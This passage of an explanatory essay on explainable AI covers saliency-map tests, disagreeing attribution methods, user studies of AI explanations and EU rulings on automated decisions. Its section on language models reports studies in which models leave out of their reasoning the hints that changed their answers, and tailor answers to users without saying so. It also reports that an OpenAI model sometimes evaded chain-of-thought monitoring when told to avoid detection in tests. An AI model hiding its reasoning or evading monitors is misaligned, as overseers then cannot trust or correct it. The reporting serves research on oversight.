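| Gradient | How much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score | Passed |
| GradCAM | How strongly each region of the last convolutional layer affects the score | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
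| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Gradients multiplied by the pixel values | Mixed |

The maps from the two methods that failed hardly changed, no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. Someone using these maps to look for faults in a network would see much the same picture whether or not the network had any.

The mixed result is a reason not to judge maps by eye. These maps mark pixels as counting for or against the answer, and those marks became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Yet the outline of a bird was still visible after several more layers had been randomised, because both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image itself appears in the map. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the map is blank there whatever the network does.

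*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the task. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those it produced for a random network. If an image contains only one object, even a good map may resemble an outline of it, so the original test may have been too harsh on guided backpropagation.

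Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a newer kind of image model, finds that the maps change a great deal, and suggests that they therefore show what the model sees, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports. Even an accurate map may explain very little. Rudin reproduces two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

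### When two methods give different reasons

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

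The interviewees didn't expect the methods to produce the same numbers, but they did expect the same facts to come out on top. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured, among other things,

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*.

If one method lists debts, income, age, missed payments and savings, and another lists debts, income, age, postcode and employer, they share three of five features, so their agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the features to be in the same order or to push the prediction in the same direction.

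They compared six methods, which make 15 pairs. Four of the methods use gradients, and the other two are LIME and a version of SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Data | Measure | Result |
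|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records, 7 facts | Rank correlation, neural network | Below zero for some defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs |
| News articles | Share of the top 11 words in the same position | Under 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs, divided into patches | Rank correlation of LIME and SHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, single pixels | Rank correlation of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

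Some of the milder results are less reassuring than they look. On the COMPAS records, the researchers compared lists of the top five facts out of seven. Two such lists chosen at random would share at least three facts, and 3.6 on average, which is an agreement of about 0.71. LIME and SHAP agree well on photographs, but this version of SHAP works much as LIME does, so both could easily be wrong in the same way.

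Krishna and colleagues also asked roughly two dozen researchers and engineers which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. Suppose a model's risk score rises with debts up to 40,000 and then stays flat, and an applicant owes 50,000. Her gradient for debts is zero because a small repayment would not change her score, but her SHAP value for debts is large because she owes much more than the average applicant. Both numbers describe the model correctly, but a loan officer who reads either as "the importance of debts" will misunderstand it.

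Retraining a model can also change its explanations. If income and spending rise and fall together, one good model may rely on income and an equally good one on spending. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) builds on this version of the Rashomon effect and proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, be stable and meet a third reasonable condition all at once.

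### What feature attributions cannot reveal

Many people prefer SHAP and Integrated Gradients because these methods have attractive mathematical properties. They are *complete*, which means that the features' scores *φ*ⱼ add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for a set of comparison cases, called the baseline:

Σ *φ*ⱼ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *E*[*f*(*X*)].

They are also *linear*. If a model only adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own.

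*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method with these two properties can be useless if the refused applicant asks whether she should pay off some of her debts. Here are two invented models that estimate her risk of default from debts alone. The baseline consists of two earlier applicants, who owed 5,000 and 30,000.

| Debts | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
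|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (baseline) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 14,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| **15,000 (the applicant)** | **0.60** | **0.60** |
| 16,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 30,000 (baseline) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The average risk in the baseline is 0.50, so in both models her debts get a score of 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10. She would probably conclude that she should repay some of the money. Repaying 1,000 lowers her risk to 0.55 in model A but raises it to 0.65 in model B, and she can't tell from the score which model the bank uses.

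By the theorem, examples like this always exist under two assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes cases outside the range she is asking about. Second, the possible models are varied enough to include one that behaves in any given way near her and follows straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and the common methods give correct answers for them.

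Suppose someone invents a rule for deciding from the scores whether risk rises or falls with debts. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting a falling model, and its specificity is the probability of correctly passing a rising one, each in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A rule that detects every falling model with a probability of at least 0.9 will therefore misjudge some rising model with a probability of at least 0.9. No rule can do better than tossing a coin, which gives a probability of 0.5 for both.

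This result concerns the worst case, which a network trained on real data may not match, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the scores would have predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on only some of the tables, and no method did well on images.

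Their remedy is to ask the model directly. The bank could run the model with debts of 14,000 and see what happens. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, it needs more runs. If the output never changes faster than the input by more than a factor *L*, the user is looking for a change of at least *ε*, and the feature varies by up to *δ*, then *n* runs at random values detect the sensitivity with a probability of

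1 − (1 − 2*ε* / (*Lδ*))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, five runs are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. But the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels where a watermark might appear on an X-ray.

They say that some methods, including RISE, the masking method from DARPA's programme, do better than SHAP on many tasks. But they add that nobody has worked out mathematically when such methods are reliable. They also recommend defining the task precisely before choosing a method, much as the reply to Rudin requires.

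### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can describe its own reasoning in words. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before giving an answer. This looks like MYCIN's trace, but the trace was a record of the rules MYCIN had applied, whereas a chain of thought is text generated by the model, as the answer is. It may not match the calculations that determine the answer.

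Because those calculations are hard to read, researchers usually test the model's written reasoning by experiment. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023, with hints such as an expert's supposed opinion, and found that the hints changed answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater detail does not necessarily make an explanation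 more faithful.

Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another, with little relation to the models' size. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint in favour of a wrong answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
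| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives it as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the earlier figure. He attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement. When the same 10,276 cases were scored by a second automatic method, the result was 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7.

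The final answer may matter more to an end user than the reasoning. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He says that the models suppress the information. That may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it, but anyone who reads only the answer would still usually not learn about the hint.

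In these tests, the hint is in the question itself, but assistants that search files and e-mail get much of their information elsewhere. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They put a clue to the user's views in either the user's message or the result of a software tool. Some clues stated the user's preference, and others, such as raw e-mails, only implied it.

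They counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to suit the answer to the user. For example, if 50 of 100 answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records the decision in 30 of those, the model has tailored the other 20 without recording it. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when the clue was only implied. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 across models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

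Researchers disagree about what such omissions mean. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. The written steps may all have contributed to the answer, which would make the account incomplete rather than false. The distinction is reasonable, but an incomplete account isn't much use to someone who needs to know about the part it omits.

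Researchers can also test whether the reasoning steps affect the result. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting errors into the reasoning to see whether they change what follows, and reports that this depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared reasoning with and without a hint on 100 questions. With the hint, far fewer steps affected the result, even on the 37 questions where the model would have chosen the same answer without it. So the same kind of text may help produce the answer in one case and contribute little to it in another.

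This matters in practice because companies read models' chains of thought to check for unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease "substantial". When instructed in tests to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded. Its chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves, though its behaviour is not necessarily worse. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

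Outside experts worry that the text could become even less informative, according to Fortune (2026). Astra's design passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which they fear will encourage other companies to build models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Examining the calculation itself

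One way to check an explanation is to study the model's internal calculations, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. Network dissection and the Charles River team's experiments on concepts were early steps in this direction. Newer work tries to trace how groups of internal signals combine to produce an answer, which lets researchers compare the method described in a model's explanation with the one it used.

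In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, added 36 and 59. They found that it ran two calculations in parallel. One roughly estimated the total, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

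The description gives a correct method for addition, but not the one the model used. The model probably learned how to explain sums from the explanations in its training text, while its own way of adding developed separately. A user could check the answer by following the stated steps, but the explanation would mislead someone trying to predict where the model's arithmetic might fail.

Rudin's argument applies to this research too. To make the calculation readable, Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of the model with a simpler approximation and traced the signals through that. They checked their findings by changing signals in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as predicted. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that following the signals for even a short prompt could take a person several hours.

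Explanations of this kind are meant for researchers, who want to know how a model works, and auditors, who want to know whether it contains a fault that nobody has noticed. Both can spend days on a question and have the training to read the results. DARPA's analyst couldn't use such an explanation because she has only minutes to judge a video clip. End users may benefit only indirectly. A diagram of internal signals would mean nothing to the refused loan applicant, but an auditor could use one to discover that the bank's network relied on the applicant's postcode.

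## Whether explanations help people make better decisions

An explanation can describe a model faithfully without helping people make better decisions. DARPA expected explanations to help users rely on AI systems appropriately, but the programme's own user studies left it largely unsettled whether they do. Researchers outside the programme have tested this on several thousand people, mostly online workers but also hospital clinicians. Explanations usually did little to improve people's decisions, and in some experiments they made mistakes harder to notice.

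### Agreeing more and judging better

In an invented example, a doctor has to decide whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, with advice from an AI system that is right about 80 of them. Because the answer is yes or no, a doctor who rejects the system's advice is right exactly when the system is wrong.

| | Right advice she accepts (of 80) | Wrong advice she rejects (of 20) | Correct diagnoses |
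|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| Explanations that make all advice more convincing | 74 | 4 | 78 |
| She accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Explanations that help her recognise wrong advice | 74 | 14 | 88 |

If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice she accepts and *b* the share of wrong advice she accepts, then

accuracy = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

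Convincing explanations raise both *a* and *b*. Her score goes up by two points because most of the advice is right, but she catches only half as many mistakes as before. If she is equally likely to accept right and wrong advice, she can't score above 80, which the system would score without her. To beat the system, she has to reject more wrong advice than right advice, as in the last row, where she rejects 14 wrong diagnoses and six right ones.

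Researchers call it *complementary performance* when a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone.

### Explanations that raise agreement

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, and more accurate alone than the people and AI together. In one study, people recognising fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI, which was right 87.0 per cent of the time by itself. When the AI is that much more accurate, people can improve just by agreeing with it more often.

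Bansal and colleagues therefore set up tasks where the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law school questions right. For the reviews, participants earned a little for each correct answer and an extra bonus if they scored above 90 per cent, which they couldn't do by following the AI blindly.

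Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, either LIME or one of the researchers had highlighted words or phrases. For the law school questions, the explanation was a short argument written by a person. Some explanations also gave the case for the second most likely answer.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when LIME's highlighting was added. In all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but no kind of explanation did significantly better than showing the recommendation and confidence. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

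The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explanations improved people's answers by 5 per cent. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less.

People liked some of the explanations anyway. Of those who saw the hand-picked highlighting on beer reviews, 70 per cent found the AI useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

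Clinicians might be harder to persuade because they know their subject. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions without them.

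Jabbour and colleagues report that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they saw an ordinary AI model's predictions and explanations. That figure combines the effects of both. When the predictions came from a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the harm.

This was close to an ideal case for explanations to help, because they showed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the highlighting had good reason to discard the advice. Perhaps many did not understand it, and Jabbour called for explanations that clinicians can follow. The clinicians were also reading written cases for a survey, and might be more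 careful with a real patient.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

A short formula leaves the user much less to guess than a highlighted image, which doesn't show how the model used the highlighted area. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes how 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw its formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula had either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same estimate in nearly every case, so only the presentation differed.

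People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, even though everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's estimate, which was far too high. The table shows whether people who could see the formula found it harder to correct this mistake than people who couldn't.

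| Experiment | People | What was different | Harder with the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the last two experiments, people who had already priced the apartment or had read the warning were more likely to have noticed the bathrooms, which fits this idea. The result is a problem for Rudin's position, because the model was interpretable and the formula was completely faithful. But it concerns only one kind of formula and people with no training in property, and an estate agent might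 have noticed three bathrooms even with the formula on the screen.

Asking people to make their own decision first is one of several ways to make them think before they accept advice. Psychologists call such methods *cognitive forcing*, and hospitals use checklists and compulsory pauses for the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such methods with 199 online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

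Some people saw the suggestion and explanation at once. In the forcing versions, people had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| The three forcing versions together | 57% | 27% |

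Forcing people to think undid less than half of the harm the bad advice had done, and it made no significant difference across all the meals. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing first works better than waiting. It also had no group that received suggestions without explanations, so it can't show what the explanations themselves added.

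The forcing versions were modestly less satisfying to use. People rated them as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but chance could explain those differences. Stronger evidence of a trade-off between satisfaction and performance is that people who trusted or liked their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

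People who enjoy mental effort also benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of completely correct replacements from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which may be due to chance.

### What the pooled results show

Results vary a great deal between experiments, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They used Hedges' *g*, which is essentially the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A *g* of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

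People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither result differed significantly according to whether the AI explained its advice or showed its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to give explanations and confidence displays less attention.

It mattered much more who was better at the task to begin with. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks:

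| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the people who need the most help with a task are also the worst at making that judgment, which gives explanations less skill to build on.

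Vaccaro and colleagues' finding about explanations is weaker than it sounds because it compares experiments that differ in many other ways. It also pools all kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words and written arguments, so useful kinds could cancel out harmful ones. They suspect that an explanation's effect depends on the type of AI, but they had too few experiments to test this.

Most of that AI was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative systems, such as language models, in a review that AI agents update by searching for studies, reading them and extracting the figures. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern is the same. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results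 allowed the second comparison.

The difference is that explanations are now associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002). Explanations from language models may be more useful than highlighted words. But, as in the pneumonia example, people may also score higher because they agree more often with a system that is usually right, without judging any better. This is plausible because the AI did much better than people on decision tasks in these studies. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their comparison is exploratory and does not establish a cause. They had also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

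### Whether the user can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a reason for the many failures: an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the advice is right.

They give the example of a maze. An AI system reports that there is a way through, and the user can't tell whether this is true without solving the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can follow it with her finger in a few seconds, because checking a path is easier than finding one. The drawing can confirm that there is a way out but can't rule one out, since a path that runs through a wall shows only that the system has made a mistake.

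The same kind of explanation can help users check an answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights "born in Ulm" in a reliable encyclopaedia, she can accept the answer without reading further. If the system calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, she still doesn't know whether the reviewer liked the film. She has to read the rest of the review, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

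Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the answer:

| Could people check the answer? | Results | Did people and AI together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but advice and confidence without explanations did so too |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were published, so this striking pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also offer a prediction that can be tested. If a user has to decide which of a maze's three exits is nearest, drawing the path to the recommended exit should not help, because the user can't compare it with the others, but drawing the shortest path to all three should.

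Checking also takes effort, and people avoid effort when they can. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the system is. An explanation may improve that impression just by being there. An explanation that is quick to check reduces the effort. A list of important features doesn't, because the answer may be right even when the reasons are bad, so a user who notices bad reasons still has to work out the answer from scratch.

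Even a poor system helps if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80 per cent accurate alone would accept the correct answers and do the rest herself, for an overall accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent. Someone who is 50 per cent accurate alone would reach 55 per cent.

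On this view, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than Rudin's argument suggests. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the one was a false account of how it did the addition, but a user could still have checked the sum by that method. Faithfulness matters more to someone, such as DARPA's drone operator, who wants to know how the system will behave next time.

Some answers can't be checked when the decision is due. Nobody can verify at sentencing that a defendant will be arrested again, so no explanation of a COMPAS score could pass Fok and Weld's test. Such cases also reveal a problem with the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice turns out to be right. Suppose a system recommends approving two identical loan applications, the loan officer follows its advice, and one borrower later defaults. By that definition, she was right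 to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, though she had no way of telling them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the system was more likely than she was to be right, given what she knew.

Written explanations from language models can be very persuasive, which makes checking more important. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive rationale may raise a doctor's trust without helping her tell correct output from incorrect. It favours language models that identify their sources, which a doctor can look up, and show uncertainty clearly, rather than only justifying their output in writing.

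### Testing the model instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorously validating models before use, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They also caution against requiring explainability before a model can be used in the clinic. London's earlier comparison with drug trials supported a similar conclusion.

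The experiment with the biased model supports them, because clinicians didn't catch the fault even with the evidence on the screen. A test that reports accuracy separately by age, however, can expose a model that goes wrong on older patients. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on decision support in hospitals, adds that clinicians may read a cause into an explanation that shows only a correlation. They could easily make that mistake with the pneumonia model, which rated asthmatics as low risk.

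Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that a post hoc explanation can help a doctor predict how a model's output would change if the patient's data changed, even though it only approximates the model. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations had this effect. They also reply to critics that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements, yet doctors rely on them. They would combine explanations with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weak points, rather than use explanation as a substitute for validation.

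The comparison with human experts is limited, because a doctor can ask a colleague what they mean and whether they have considered something else, but can't question a heat map. Hatherley and colleagues are still right that validation isn't enough. Even if a test shows that a model is correct for 90 per cent of patients, the doctor has to decide whether the patient in front of her is one of the other 10 per cent. Confidence figures and warnings about unusual cases may help with that. An explanation would have to help more than these do, and few have done so in experiments.

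This evidence seems to justify Ghassemi and colleagues' caution about requiring explanations. Images like those in Jabbour's study could satisfy a rule that every clinical model must come with an explanation. But the evidence does not justify forbidding explanations, particularly where a hospital has tested them and found that they help its own staff.

### Where explanations have helped

The best result in medicine comes from a study by Senoner and colleagues, described by Hatherley and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's advice alone. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is the change needed in the last row of the pneumonia table. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory, because a radiologist can look at the marked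 spot and judge for herself whether there is a lesion. A clinician diagnosing the cause of a patient's breathing problems has no such spot to check.

Saliency maps don't always help specialists, however. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own and 87.7 per cent of the time with the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised this to 88.5 per cent, but that increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

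Some studies report that explanations improved decisions but can't show that people judged the AI's advice any better. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations made diagnoses more accurate, but all the AI's advice in the experiment was correct, so any explanation that made clinicians agree with it more often would have raised accuracy.

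Explanations have a better record outside single decisions. Fok and Weld limit their argument to people acting on advice, and say that explanations may be more useful for debugging and auditing a model. In the apartment experiments, for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms, so they invented the apartment with three bathrooms. They were looking for a weakness and had time to think, while their participants had to estimate a price and move on to the next apartment.

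## Laws and government research since the programme

None of those experiments tested whether an explanation helps people challenge a decision about themselves, and DARPA's plan had no measure for it either. Lawmakers and courts, especially in Europe, have given this question much more attention. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, four months before DARPA published its call, and the regulation has applied since May 2018.

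### What the European regulation requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

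Articles 13 to 15 also entitle people who face such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies must provide it when they collect the data, and again if the person asks.

Neither set of articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create rights by themselves.

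Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman nevertheless predicted in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation", and the idea spread quickly among computer scientists. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text moved it to the recital.

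They also distinguished between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A bank can tell every applicant in advance that its model uses income, debts and payment history, but it can tell an applicant that it refused her because of her debts only after the decision. Since companies must provide the "meaningful information" when they collect the data, before any decision is made, Wachter and colleagues concluded that this information could only be about the system. Article 15 uses the same words, so they read it the same way. Their opponents replied that information about a system is hardly meaningful to someone who wants to contest a decision if it doesn't help her understand that decision.

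### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy their scores from another company, so it was also unclear who would owe the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

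A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which facts it used and how it weighted them. It also argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

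The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the score suggests. It doesn't cover scores that people weigh along with many other factors. A judge who consults a risk score but also considers the crime and the defendant's history, as in the Loomis case, would probably not be drawing on the score strongly enough for the ruling to apply, and it might be hard to prove if he were.

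### Dun & Bradstreet: what the person must be told

The dispute over the right to explanation lasted until February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator turned down a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged, by automated assessment, that she couldn't afford the payments. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

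An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the agency provided nothing more, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. A second court asked an expert what the agency should have to disclose, and he listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
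- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was true.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system works and of the result it reached in their case. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person could not follow either.

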